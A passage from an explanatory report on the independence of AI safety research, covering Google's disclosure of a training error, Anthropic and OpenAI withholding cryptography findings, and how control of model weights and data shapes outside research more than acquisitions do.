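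Google's report is also evidence that companies sometimes publish unflattering results. Admitting the mistake was embarrassing, but it let Google explain why its current practice is better. Readers can't tell how many other training errors Google found, or whether it would have published this one if the model had already harmed someone. With access to the training records, outside researchers could check the figures and look for other errors, though they couldn't replace the people who discovered this one.

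### Secrecy about cryptography

Some safety findings are dangerous to publish. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to recent findings about weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. They had told the US government about the weaknesses and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They also said the public faced no immediate threat.

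The secrecy looks justified for now. A university that discovered the same weaknesses should also warn those responsible for the affected systems before publishing an attack. Anthropic and OpenAI are fierce competitors, so a joint restriction is unlikely to be a way of keeping secrets from each other. The restriction is easier to defend than blocking a paper to avoid offending a competitor, which DeepMind may have done with its disputed paper on ChatGPT.

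But outsiders have to trust the companies' word that the danger isn't immediate. Researchers who find a software fault often set a date for publishing it, which puts pressure on whoever has to fix it. Without a date or an outside judge, temporary secrecy can last long after the danger has passed. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser has argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because other countries and laboratories may make the same discoveries.

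Independent cryptographers could check the findings under a confidentiality agreement without publishing an attack. They would still depend on the companies for access, but not for their salaries. If they could also say publicly whether they agreed with the companies' assessment, the public would not have to rely solely on the firms whose models made the discoveries.

### Purchases and control of the models

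Very little of this evidence involves the purchase of a university group. The professors who moved in 2026 took ordinary jobs or went on leave. Gebru worked in a research organisation that Google built itself, and OpenAI has never belonged to another company. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI staff who refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice only after the news site Vox exposed it.

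The study of safety papers can't isolate the effect of a purchase either, because Strauss and colleagues combined DeepMind with the rest of Google.

DeepMind is the main case where an acquisition mattered. Google could move DeepMind's responsibility team because it owned the laboratory. But some of that team may have come from Google, which had transferred its own responsible-AI teams to DeepMind in 2024. Even without the acquisition, DeepMind could have put its safety staff under its lobbyists or forbidden them to criticise the company.

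Control of the models explains more about the room for independent research than acquisitions do. The company that holds the weights, training records and users' conversations decides what outsiders can study, whether it bought its researchers' start-up, hired them one by one or was founded by them. Meta widened that room in October 2026 by releasing a powerful model, with no change in who owned its laboratory. OpenAI widened it temporarily by letting METR investigate its agents.

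A sale can still be a chance to protect independent safety research, because the sellers can refuse to sign until the buyer accepts their terms. As far as anyone has reported, DeepMind's founders asked for an ethics board and limits on military use, but not for outside researchers' right to examine its systems. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* calls what happened to the military limits a cautionary tale and describes the resignation of Alex Turner, who had tried and failed to stop Google from giving the US military almost unlimited use of its models.
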